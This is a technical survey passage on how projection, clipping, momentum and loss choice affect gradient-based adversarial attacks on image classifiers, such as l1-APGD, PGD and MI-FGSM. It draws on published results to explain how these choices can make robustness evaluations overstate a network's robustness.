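A lemma in *Mind the box* shows that the exact projection always lies at least as far from the original image, in l1 distance, as the result of projecting onto the ball and then the box. It lies strictly farther whenever the ball projection falls outside the box and the exact projection uses the full allowance. The shortcut ends up closer because it sets λ without accounting for how much the box will remove. In the example, it subtracts 0.35 from every change when 0.2 would have been enough.

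Croce and Hein conclude that the shortcut "hides" part of the allowed set from the attack. The attack can still reach every allowed point, since both projections leave valid points unchanged, but the shortcut keeps pulling the search inwards. Suppose the attack has reached (0.1, 0.4) and the next step adds 0.25 to the first pixel, which has no room left. The exact projection returns (0.1, 0.4) again. The step brings the total change to 0.75, so the shortcut subtracts 0.125 from both pixels and then clips the first. It returns (0.1, 0.275), which undoes some of the progress on the second pixel.

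The shortcut weakens steps most when they move few pixel values, because such steps push each value further. Croce and Hein simulated this with random images and random gradients. When a step moved fewer than 50 pixel values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while the shortcut landed far inside it. SLIDE moves 31 values at a time on CIFAR-10, so they expect the shortcut to hurt it badly. However, the simulated steps had a total size of 12, about four times the 3.06 that SLIDE uses, so the simulation probably exaggerates the damage to SLIDE.

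### A step direction that allows for the box

The box also makes the best l1 step change more pixels. Suppose the gradient in the example is (2, 1). The one-coordinate rule gives (0.5, 0), clipping to the box reduces this to (0.1, 0), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.2. The best valid step is (0.1, 0.4), with a predicted rise of 0.6.

Croce and Hein prove the general rule, which is to move the pixel values in order of gradient size, largest first, each as far as the box allows, until the total change reaches ε. The last one may move only part of the way. If pixel values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, each can move 0.5 on average, so reaching an ε of 12 should take about 24 of them. The exact expected number is 24.7. Pixel values in real photographs are not spread uniformly, so this figure is only a rough guide.

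Moving only 25 of 3,072 values per step would still be slow in an attack of 100 steps. Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, therefore moves many values at first and fewer later. Its first steps move the fifth of the pixel values with the largest gradients, by equal amounts that add up to ε. After every 4% of the step budget, the attack counts how many values differ from the original in its best iterate so far and sets the number to move to two thirds of that count. If this number has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, the attack returns to the full step size and resumes from the best iterate. Otherwise, it divides its step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Standard Auto-PGD also adapts its step size, but by a different rule. By the end of a run, the number of values l1-APGD moves per step is on average close to the theoretical 2ε, although the code doesn't enforce this.

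### Searching in larger balls first

The points with the highest loss tend to lie on the edges and corners of the l1 ball, where most pixel values are unchanged. They are hard to find if the search must stay inside the ball at every step. A larger l1 ball contains these points in its interior, so a search within it has more freedom to approach them.

l1-APGD uses this by running in three phases. It spends 30% of its steps with a limit of 3ε, 30% with 2ε, and the last 40% with ε. On CIFAR-10 with 100 steps, the limits are 36, 24 and 12. At the start of each new phase, the attack projects its best point exactly onto the smaller set and continues from there. Most of the iterates in the first 60 steps break the real limit, so a misclassification there proves nothing. An evaluator must count successes only in the final phase.

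In *Mind the box*, this schedule gave higher losses and lower robust accuracy than searching at ε throughout. It often overtook the older attacks after a few steps in the final phase. Even the single-radius version with 25 steps beat the older l1 versions of PGD with 100 steps.

### How much exact projection gains

To isolate the effect of the projection, Croce and Hein ran four attacks with both versions of the projection: l1-APGD with one radius, l1-APGD with three radii, SLIDE, and the l1 attack of Maini and colleagues. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 steps and two robust networks. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case. The older attacks improved slightly, while l1-APGD improved a lot, and the gain was larger on the network trained against l2 attacks than on the one trained against l1 attacks. Croce and Hein plot these gains but do not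 tabulate them.

Their tabulated results are for the complete l1-APGD, which combines exact projection with adaptive steps and the three radii. At a limit of 12 and 100 steps, it gave a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points, with a median of 5.3. These figures are therefore not a measure of exact projection alone. Part of the gap comes from the number of pixel values that SLIDE moves per step, as the middle column of this selection shows:

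| Network | SLIDE, default | SLIDE, best of five settings | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l1-APGD | 66.6% | 64.4% | 61.3% |
| Maini and colleagues, trained on the average loss over several norms | 53.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| Trained against l2 attacks | 35.1% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| Trained against l∞ attacks | 14.2% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients | 33.3% | 28.2% | 41.4% |

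The last row is the one exception among the 12. Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, reduced robust accuracy to 20.2% there. Gradient-based attacks do not benefit from a better projection when their gradients are useless. Square Attack also needed a change for l1, because its usual method of clipping candidates to the box performed poorly. Croce and Hein tripled the size of each candidate and projected it exactly.

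On Maini and colleagues' network, SLIDE was weaker than l1-APGD even with more computation. Ten restarts of SLIDE lowered robust accuracy to 52.3%, while five runs of l1-APGD with the same number of steps each lowered it to 48.9%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 60, l1-APGD lowered robust accuracy from SLIDE's 11.5% to 6.3% on a network trained against l∞ attacks, but only from 44.7% to 43.6% on one trained against l2 attacks.

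Published l1 robustness figures had been too high. Maini and colleagues, whose attack used the shortcut, had reported 54.0% and 53.0% for two networks, but an l1 version of AutoAttack built around l1-APGD gave 46.8% and 46.5%. Taking the worst result for each image from five older attacks gave 47.3% and 46.8%. So an evaluator could have found nearly all of the overstatement without l1-APGD by running a more varied set of attacks, with more than twice the computation.

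The choice of attack mattered more in adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained one network against ten-step SLIDE, and it seemed robust when tested with the same attack. But its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to nearly zero about 4,000 iterations into training. A network trained against ten-step l1-APGD kept 60.3% accuracy under the l1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network. They suspect that SLIDE fails in training because it always changes the same number of pixel values, so the network learns to resist only that kind of change. The experiment does not show how much the projection contributed.

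### What current libraries do

For l2, Liang and colleagues observed that clipping to the box and then projecting onto the ball comes much closer to the exact projection than the reverse order, and they wrote that AutoAttack clips to the box first. However, *apgd eval*, an adapted copy of AutoAttack's Auto-PGD code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rescales the change to the l2 ball and then clips to the box. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, does the same in its own version of Auto-PGD. Neither is the official repository, but both derive from it, so Liang and colleagues probably reversed AutoAttack's order. The original Auto-PGD paper by Croce and Hein doesn't specify an order, because its formula projects onto the whole allowed set.

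There is little sign that this has changed. Torchattacks still projected onto the ball and then the box in June 2026, and an older version of CleverHans uses the same order in its PGD code. Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack*, a September 2025 record of the official repository, dates the latest code change to May 2024 and lists no change to the l2 projection among the project's announcements. Anyone who writes an l2 attack can avoid most of the loss by clipping before rescaling, which takes no extra computation.

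The choice of library matters more for l1. AutoAttack has included an l1 version since March 2021, and the copy on Hugging Face contains both the exact projection and the three-radius schedule. Torchattacks offers Auto-PGD only for l∞ and l2, and CleverHans rejects l1 in its PGD code, so an evaluator who needs an l1 figure should use AutoAttack or implement the exact projection.

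## How clipping after each step interferes with the search

Under an l∞ limit, clipping returns the nearest valid picture, so any harm it does must show up in later steps. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constrained Gradient Descent* that it does cause harm. PGD uses the gradient of a loss that has no term for the limit, and clips the picture only afterwards. The gradient may therefore point out of the allowed set while the adversarial examples inside it lie in another direction. Lin and colleagues call clipping an ad hoc operation that can work against the attacker's aim, and they built an attack that puts the limit into the loss instead. Their argument doesn't establish how often clipping spoils a step or how much that weakens the attack.

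### The effect on a single step

Let gᵢ be the gradient for one pixel value and vᵢ the change in that value after clipping. The permitted interval always contains the current value, so clipping can shorten the move α · sign(gᵢ), even to zero, but can never reverse it. It follows that

gᵢ · vᵢ = |gᵢ| · |vᵢ| ≥ 0 for each pixel value, and

g · v = Σ |gᵢ| · |vᵢ| ≥ 0 for the whole picture.

The quantity g · v is the first-order gain, the rise in the loss that the gradient predicts. It is zero only if every value with a nonzero gradient is at an end of its interval, with its gradient pointing outwards.

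No other change that moves each value by at most α and stays in the allowed set has a larger first-order gain than the clipped step, because the clipped step makes each term of the sum as large as its own interval permits. If the gradient points out of the allowed set at some pixels, the steps at the other pixels are therefore unaffected. In the third step of the worked example with ε = 0.03, the second pixel had no room left, but the first still moved by its full 0.01.

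A similar result holds for other norms if the step follows the gradient itself and the projection is exact. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, use a general inequality for projections, which for a step of α · g gives

g · v ≥ ‖v‖₂² / α.

The gain is therefore positive whenever the picture moves at all. The shortcut of projecting onto the ball and then the box doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier l1 example, it moved the change from (0.1, 0.4) back to (0.1, 0.275). With a gradient of (2, 1), the first-order gain is −0.125.

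All of this relies on a linear prediction, which can be wrong for a long step on a curved loss. Suppose that changing two pixels by a and b brightness steps changes the loss by a + b − (a − b)². Both gradients are 1 at the start, and moving both pixels by 2 raises the loss by 4. If the first pixel is already at its limit, clipping leaves a change of (0, 2). The linear prediction is that the loss rises by 2, but it falls by 2 because the squared term lowers the loss when the pixels change by different amounts. With a step of 0.5, the clipped change would be (0, 0.5), and the loss would rise by 0.25.

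Shortening the steps generally solves this problem. If M bounds how fast the gradient can change from point to point, a gradient step with exact projection raises the loss whenever the step size α is below 2/M and the step changes the image. Nguyen and Nguyen derive a broader condition that reduces to this one when the attack follows the gradient exactly. Many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite M holds over the whole allowed set and the result is only a guide. The argument also fails with momentum, because the step then follows a mixture of old and new gradients and can move a pixel value against its current gradient.

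### How often clipped updates fail

Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how often clipped updates fail in practice, though they attacked models that use test-time adaptation rather than running an ordinary robustness test. These models keep adjusting their own parameters on incoming, unlabelled images. The attacker adds altered images to a shared batch to make the adapted model give a chosen label to other users' images that carry a trigger pattern. The attack ran for 500 updates without sign steps, on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit of 16/255.

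Nguyen and Nguyen compared this attack with a version that discards any clipped update that doesn't improve the attack's loss. Across five adaptation methods, this version discarded 3.18% to 3.41% of updates, or about 16 in each run of 500. Its success rate was lower than the original attack's for all five methods, by 0.18 to 0.38 percentage points.

Clipping may have spoiled an even smaller share of the updates, because some would probably have failed without it. The update direction also served a second goal, keeping the model's other predictions normal, and the gradients of the two goals conflicted in 99.9% of updates.

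The filter could also leave standard PGD stuck. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack draws a new random batch for each update, so it can try a different step from the same point after a rejection. Standard PGD would compute the same gradient and have the same step rejected again, unless it shortened the step. A low failure rate for single updates also does not rule out a slow or badly directed search, since each improvement in the loss can be small.

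### Lost movement

A pixel value contributes nothing to the next step once it is at its limit and its gradient points outwards. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly values reach that limit in a seven-step attack with ε = 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With ordinary PGD, 31.7% of pixel values were at the limit after one step and 86.9% after seven.

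If the gradients of all the values at the limit pointed outwards, the eighth step would move only about 400 of the 3,072 values. The true loss of movement is smaller, because a value at the limit moves by the full α as soon as its gradient points inwards. The measurement therefore gives an upper bound on the movement lost to clipping. A high share of values at the limit also doesn't mean the attack is weak. If the loss were linear, the best point would have every value with a nonzero gradient at its limit.

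Yang and colleagues also prove that, for a network with a single hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the increase in loss from one step is at most proportional to how far the picture moves after clipping. A step that hardly moves the picture therefore cannot raise the loss much. They conclude that larger changes lead to larger gains, but an upper bound does not establish that.

Their experiments test this more directly, using two attacks whose steps are proportional to the gradient, without the sign function. One clips the perturbation after every step, as PGD does. The other keeps an unclipped running total of its steps and clips only the copy it passes to the network. The table compares both with ordinary PGD.

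| After step | PGD with sign steps: at limit | PGD with sign steps: robust accuracy | Gradient steps, clipped total: at limit | Gradient steps, clipped total: robust accuracy | Gradient steps, unclipped total: at limit | Gradient steps, unclipped total: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 65.51% | 24.2% | 58.74% | 34.5% | 55.65% |
| 3 | 74.5% | 46.74% | 47.8% | 46.70% | 60.1% | 45.14% |
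| 5 | 83.2% | 43.84% | 55.3% | 44.98% | 67.0% | 43.40% |
| 7 | 86.9% | 43.19% | 59.1% | 44.54% | 70.6% | 42.88% |

Clipping the running total weakened the gradient-sized attack, leaving robust accuracy 1.66 points higher after seven steps. This happens because gradients vary widely in size. If two pixel values have gradients of 100 and 1, a step that moves the second by 1 moves the first by 100, which clipping cuts to the limit of 8. If the first value's next gradient is −1, the clipped attack immediately moves it from 8 to 7, because clipping has discarded the information that the outward gradient was a hundred times larger. The unclipped total only falls from 100 to 99, so the value stays at 8.

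However, the 1.66-point difference does not isolate the effect of clipping, because Yang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each attack. The table therefore compares the best version they found of each. Both gradient-sized attacks start from the original image, so their first steps would be identical if they used the same step size. But their results already differ by about three points after that step, when clipping the total perturbation could not yet have had any effect.

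The same pattern appears in 19 other tests on models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at various limits. The attack with the unclipped total always gave a lower robust accuracy than its clipped counterpart, by 0.08 to 5.74 points (median 0.71). Its advantage over ordinary PGD was smaller, with a median of 0.33 points and a maximum of 1.15, and it had none in two tests. Clipping weakens sign steps less because they already discard the size of the gradient.

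These attacks take seven steps, and the advantage over ordinary PGD shrinks when both take more. Yang and colleagues saw this on the first network, at a limit of 16/255, as they increased the steps from 5 to 20. The movement lost to clipping therefore matters most when an attack must be short, as in adversarial training. It is a minor source of overstated robustness for an evaluator who can run hundreds of steps.

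### Cycles

More steps do not help if the attack keeps returning to the same images. Suppose an attack can change a pixel value by at most 8, in units of 1/255, with a step size of 2, and the loss is highest at a change of 7. Starting from the original image, the change grows to 2, 4, 6 and then 8. This is past the maximum, so the gradient is negative and the next step brings the change back to 6. There the gradient is positive, so the change returns to 8. It alternates between 6 and 8 for the rest of the run and never reaches 7.

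This oscillation comes from the fixed step of 2, which is too long to land on 7, so the value would alternate between 6 and 8 even without clipping. Clipping stops any value whose gradient keeps the same sign at 8 or −8. Without a limit, that value would move 2 further at every step, and the picture as a whole would never repeat. Once every value is either alternating or stuck at a limit, the whole picture repeats exactly.

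Clipping also erases differences between starting points. If the random start is 0.3, the value rises to 2.3, 4.3 and then 6.3. The next step would take it to 8.3, but clipping cuts it to 8, and it then alternates between 6 and 8 as before.

Doldo and colleagues recorded a loop of this kind on the CIFAR-10 model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They measured the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients, which is 1 when all signs agree and −1 when all are opposite. It settled at about 0.7, which means that about 15% of the signs flipped at each step, while the signs two steps apart became identical. In a loop of two pictures, a value whose gradient keeps its sign must already be at its limit, because otherwise it would keep moving in the same direction. So about 2,600 of the 3,072 values were stuck at their limits and about 460 were alternating.

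With a fixed step size, no momentum and a deterministic network, the next picture depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier picture, it is therefore in a loop and will keep repeating the pictures that followed. The network has already classified all of them correctly, so the attack can stop there without changing the measured robust accuracy.

In exact arithmetic, every such run must eventually repeat. With steps of ε/4 from a clean start, and ignoring the box constraint, each pixel value has only nine possible positions. But 3,072 such values allow about 10²⁹³¹ pictures, so the run may not repeat within any practical number of steps.

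Doldo and colleagues added a check for repeats to the 1,000-step attack that they ran on 12 models. Storing every picture would take too much memory, so the attack stores only the dot product of each perturbation with a fixed random vector. They compared the total number of steps with and without the check. Both versions stopped on each image at the first success, so the savings come entirely from images that survived. Each row lists one figure per model, in the same order.

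| Dataset | Steps saved by the check | Median steps on a surviving image, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.7%, 89.9%, 90.8%, 91.0%, 91.8% | 578, 88, 82, 79, 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7%, 1.7%, 95.6%, 96.2% | 1,000, 1,000, 37, 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.8%, 95.4%, 96.4% | 442, 40, 33 |

On eight of the 12 models, the attack entered a loop within 100 steps on at least half of the surviving images. On two CIFAR-100 models, it hardly ever entered one within 1,000 steps. Loops of two pictures were common, and loops of four or more appeared much more often on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. Doldo and colleagues found that every loop lay on the boundary of the l∞ ball. They suspect this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its boundary. The pinning described above probably contributes too, since a loop in the interior would require every pixel value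 with a nonzero gradient to reverse direction.

Loops are one reason robust accuracy can level off before an attack has found all the adversarial examples it could. For the last CIFAR-10 model in the table, half of the surviving images were already in a loop after 33 steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would have tested no new pictures for those images.

Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack as soon as each run entered a loop, and the restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. On those seven models, the loops therefore wasted a lot of computation but caused the attack to miss few adversarial examples. However, the restarts all used the same step size of ε/4, so they could have missed the same narrow maxima. Shortening the step after a loop is a better test of that possibility, and Auto-PGD makes a similar adjustment automatically.

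### Stale momentum

Momentum can break a loop because the next step then depends on earlier gradients as well as the current picture. For the same reason, an attack with momentum can return to an earlier picture without being in a loop, so Doldo and colleagues' check isn't valid for such attacks. Momentum also creates a new problem with clipping.

The standard example is MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum of gradients, called the velocity m, and takes its sign steps from that sum:

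mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + g / ‖g‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)).

The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose their influence. Dividing g by the sum of its absolute entries gives each step's gradient the same total weight. Clipping changes the picture x but not the velocity m, so the velocity can keep growing after a pixel value has stopped changing.

Suppose μ is 0.9 and one pixel value has had a gradient of 1 for many steps, leaving aside the division by ‖g‖₁. Its velocity approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, even if the value reached its limit long ago. If the gradient then changes to −1, the velocity over the next seven steps is 8.0, 6.2, 4.6, 3.1, 1.8, 0.6 and −0.4. The value stays at its limit for six steps and moves inwards on the seventh, whereas plain PGD would have moved it inwards on the first.

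Dong and colleagues' own settings largely avoid this. They start from the original image and use a step size of ε/T for a run of T steps, so a value can reach the l∞ limit only on the last step and can never pass it. It can still get stuck earlier at the box limits of 0 and 1. In a ten-step run, a value that takes one step in the wrong direction can end no further than 0.8ε from the original. Their default decay factor is 1.0, which makes the velocity a plain sum of all past gradients, so after ten outward gradients it takes eleven equal inward ones to reverse the velocity's direction.

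The problem becomes serious when an evaluator adds momentum to a typical PGD attack. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that PGD has to clip because it starts from a random point and does not tie its step size to ε/T. With steps of ε/4, values can reach the limit within a few steps and stay there for most of the run while their velocity builds up.

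Dong and colleagues' results are little help in measuring how much clipping interferes with the search, because they designed MI-FGSM to produce adversarial examples that also fool other models. In ten-step attacks with a limit of 16/255 on four undefended ImageNet networks, the attack succeeded on at least 98.5% of images with or without momentum, which left little room for either version to do better. Momentum made successive steps more alike, and in most tests on other models it more than doubled the success rate.

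### Two forms of momentum that clipping separates

*On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, 2024) explains why convergence proofs for the heavy-ball method do not carry over to MI-FGSM. The heavy-ball method is an older optimisation method that adds part of the last move, β · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁), to each gradient step. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack that follows its velocity directly is equivalent to the heavy-ball method if their parameters match. MI-FGSM breaks this equivalence because the sign function makes the length of the move independent of the velocity, the division by ‖g‖₁ rescales each gradient, and clipping shortens the move again. These operations also interact with each other and with the step size and decay factor.

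A heavy-ball term can also remedy stale momentum. It uses the difference between successive iterates, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, so it includes only the movement that remained after clipping, whereas the velocity in MI-FGSM includes all the movement the attack attempted. If a pixel value has been at its limit for two successive iterates, the difference is zero for that value, so it has no momentum and the first inward gradient moves it inwards. Long and colleagues use the heavy-ball form in their attack, and Auto-PGD also bases its momentum on the difference between iterates. An evaluator who prefers to keep a velocity can get a similar effect by setting it to zero wherever a value is at its limit and the velocity points outwards.

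Some of the problem would remain without clipping or momentum, because sign steps can fail to converge even on simple problems with a single peak. Tao and colleagues trace this to the sign function, which in effect divides each gradient entry by its own size. For example, if a and b are the changes to two pixels, the loss −4|a − b| − |a + b − 10| is highest when both equal 5. If a is larger than b and their sum is below 10, the gradient is (−3, 5), so a sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount. If b is larger, the step does the reverse. The sum a + b therefore never changes, however short the steps, unless a and b become exactly equal. A step in proportion to the gradient would increase the sum and approach the peak.

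If an attack performs better after dropping both clipping and the sign function, we can't tell which change helped. This makes it easy to blame clipping for a problem caused by the sign function.

### Adam and other adaptive steps

Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, divides by recent gradient sizes instead of taking the sign of the gradient. It keeps moving averages of the gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get each step. The usual decay factors are 0.9 for the gradients and 0.99 or 0.999 for the squares. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) computes its steps from such a ratio, then clips the accumulated perturbation to the l∞ ball.

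The average gradient and the average of the squared gradients can both become outdated while a pixel value is at its limit. With gradients of constant size, the average gradient takes seven opposing steps to change sign, as in the MI-FGSM example. The delay is longer when the new gradients are smaller than the old ones. If a long run of outward gradients of size 10 is followed by inward gradients of size 1, the average changes sign only on the 23rd step. By then the average of the squares, with a decay factor of 0.999, is still about 98, while the new gradients alone would give 1. As a result, once the average gradient has settled near −1, the value moves at only about a tenth of the normal step size. An MI-FGSM attack with a decay factor of 0.9 would also take 23 steps to change direction, but would then move the value at full speed.

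Tao and colleagues use a related design in their attack AdaMI, which divides the velocity by the square root of a moving average of its own squares. They prove that it converges if the loss has a single peak within the allowed set, and they argue that this assumption is reasonable because the set is small. Mądry and colleagues found separate peaks in CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks, which is evidence against it. In ten-step attacks on ImageNet images with ε = 8/255, AdaMI improved the loss faster than MI-FGSM, but both succeeded on every image against the undefended network they attacked directly. Both clip after every step, so the faster progress came from replacing the sign function and changing the step sizes.

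## Choosing the loss that the attack maximises

Either clipping or the loss can stop a picture from changing during an attack. If the gradient of the loss is zero, a sign step changes no pixels, even when every pixel value is far from its limits. If the loss steers the attack towards a class it cannot reach within ε, pixel values move to their limits and stay there, as they do when clipping stalls the search. A better projection helps in neither case, but a different loss may make the attack succeed immediately.

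### How confidence removes the cross-entropy gradient

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its softmax probability. The cross-entropy loss is then

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the last term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so this equals

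∇ₓCE = Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y).

Each term of the gradient is the direction in which one wrong class's score rises fastest relative to the true class's score, weighted by that wrong class's probability. If the network gives the true class a probability close to one, the wrong classes' probabilities are all close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

In exact arithmetic, a very small gradient would hardly matter to an l∞ attack, because a sign step ignores the gradient's size. But computers store extremely small numbers as zero. For example, if three classes have logits (3, 1, 0) and the first class is the true one, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Multiplying the network's logits by 100 keeps the order of the classes the same for every image, so the new network has exactly the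 same adversarial examples. For this image, however, the second class now has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and the third an even smaller one. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0. All three derivatives are then zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

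*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a wrong class's probability becomes zero once its logit trails the highest one by about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. Rounding distorts the 32-bit gradient much earlier. Once the gap reaches about 17, the true class's probability, p_y, rounds to exactly 1, which removes the true class's term from the gradient. The remaining terms direct the attack to raise the wrong classes' logits, but not to lower the true class's.

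Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, with no other change to the attack, gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. The same test is easy to run on any network whose logits the evaluator can access.

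Attack code can worsen the problem by averaging the loss over a batch of images, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. For a batch of 1,000, this lowers the thresholds above by ln 1,000, or about 7. That matters little in 32-bit arithmetic but a lot in 16-bit, where the threshold falls from 17 to 10. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes a loss of attack strength to this averaging, which is the default in TensorFlow and PyTorch. Summing the loss instead avoids the problem.

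### Losses built from differences between logits

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner favoured after comparing several candidates, leaves out the probabilities altogether:

margin = max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes.

The gradient of the margin loss is ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), where i is the strongest wrong class, and its weight is 1 however confident the network is. The margin loss also matches the attacker's goal more closely than cross-entropy does, because it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the picture. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so a defender could make its gradient underflow too by dividing the logits by a large enough number.

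Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on be the logits from highest to lowest:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither. The three-class example shows the difference between the losses:

| Loss | Value for (3, 1, 0) | Value for (300, 100, 0) | Effect of the multiplication on the input gradient |
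|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.170 | 0 | becomes zero |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | 100 times as large, same direction |
| DLR | −0.667 | −0.667 | none |

DLR also has a weakness when the two strongest wrong classes are tied. For a correctly classified picture, its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is −(z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)². A tie makes this zero, so the attack raises one wrong class's logit relative to the other's without directly lowering the true class's logit.

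A third option is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step. Yu and Xu first proposed dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest, which turns both (3, 1, 0) and (300, 100, 0) into (1.5, 0.5, 0). In Yu and colleagues' tests with 100 steps, this division lowered the robust accuracy of the Atzmon network from 79.12% to 40.15%, compared with 40.07% for the margin loss and 45.10% for DLR. Their 2025 version recalculates the best scale before each step, but it improved on the simpler rule by at most 0.19 points on any network they tested.

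Rescaling also lowered the figures for many ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by about two or three points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to floating-point error as well, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because rescaling changes the weights pᵢ, and therefore the direction of the step, even in exact arithmetic. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations.

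### Trying each wrong class in turn

The margin loss targets the wrong class with the highest score at the current point, but the attack may only be able to succeed with a different class. Suppose an attack can change a single pixel value by d, between −8 and 8 brightness steps. Class A trails the true class by 5 − 0.5d and class B trails it by 5 + 0.75d. At d = 8, A still trails by 1, so the attack can never reach A. At d = −8, B leads by 1. From any start above zero, A scores higher than B, so maximising the margin loss pushes d up to 8, where clipping holds it because the gradient still points outwards. An evaluator could easily blame clipping for the failure, although the adversarial example is at the other end of the interval.

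Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) use an example of this kind in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* to argue for a separate run against each wrong class. With the margin loss, a run from a random start succeeds half the time, so two runs find the adversarial example with probability 75%. If one run maximises z_A − z_y and the other maximises z_B − z_y, the pair always finds it. The attack is still untargeted, because success in any run counts.

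The argument extends to every linear classifier. Each difference zᵢ − z_y is then linear and has no false peaks on a convex allowed set, so one run per wrong class is certain to find the worst case. The margin and cross-entropy losses are convex, so a search that climbs them can end at different peaks depending on where it starts. Gowal and colleagues tested ordinary PGD with two restarts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attack could break, but on only 92.39% of those where just one wrong class was reachable. It did worse when there were more classes and few of them were reachable. Robust networks are likely to be in that position, because good training leaves few wrong classes within reach.

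Deep networks are not linear, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that a network is nearly linear within the ball. Gowal and colleagues compared their attack with carefully tuned PGD, giving each 180,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, their attack reduced robust accuracy to 44.05% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for PGD. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which is much less linear, PGD was slightly stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for their attack. For that network, using more starting points helped more than using more target classes.

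Croce and Hein adapted DLR to a chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because the original one could cancel the numerator. With logits (3, 1, 0) and the third class as the target, the old denominator would give a loss of −3/3 = −1. The loss would stay at −1 as long as the ranking of the logits didn't change, so its gradient would be zero. The new version needs at least four classes.

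The choice of loss greatly changed the measured robustness of some defences that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. The table gives the robust accuracy of selected CIFAR-10 networks under Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. The version of Pang and colleagues' defence in the table replaces the usual training loss and does not use adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
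|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 89.69% | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

Pang and colleagues' network has no robustness, although it appears by far the most robust of the five when the attack maximises cross-entropy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 35.82%, so adversarial examples were not hard to find. The pattern resembles the vanishing gradients of the Atzmon network. For the last two networks, the choice of loss changes accuracy under attack by only about two points.

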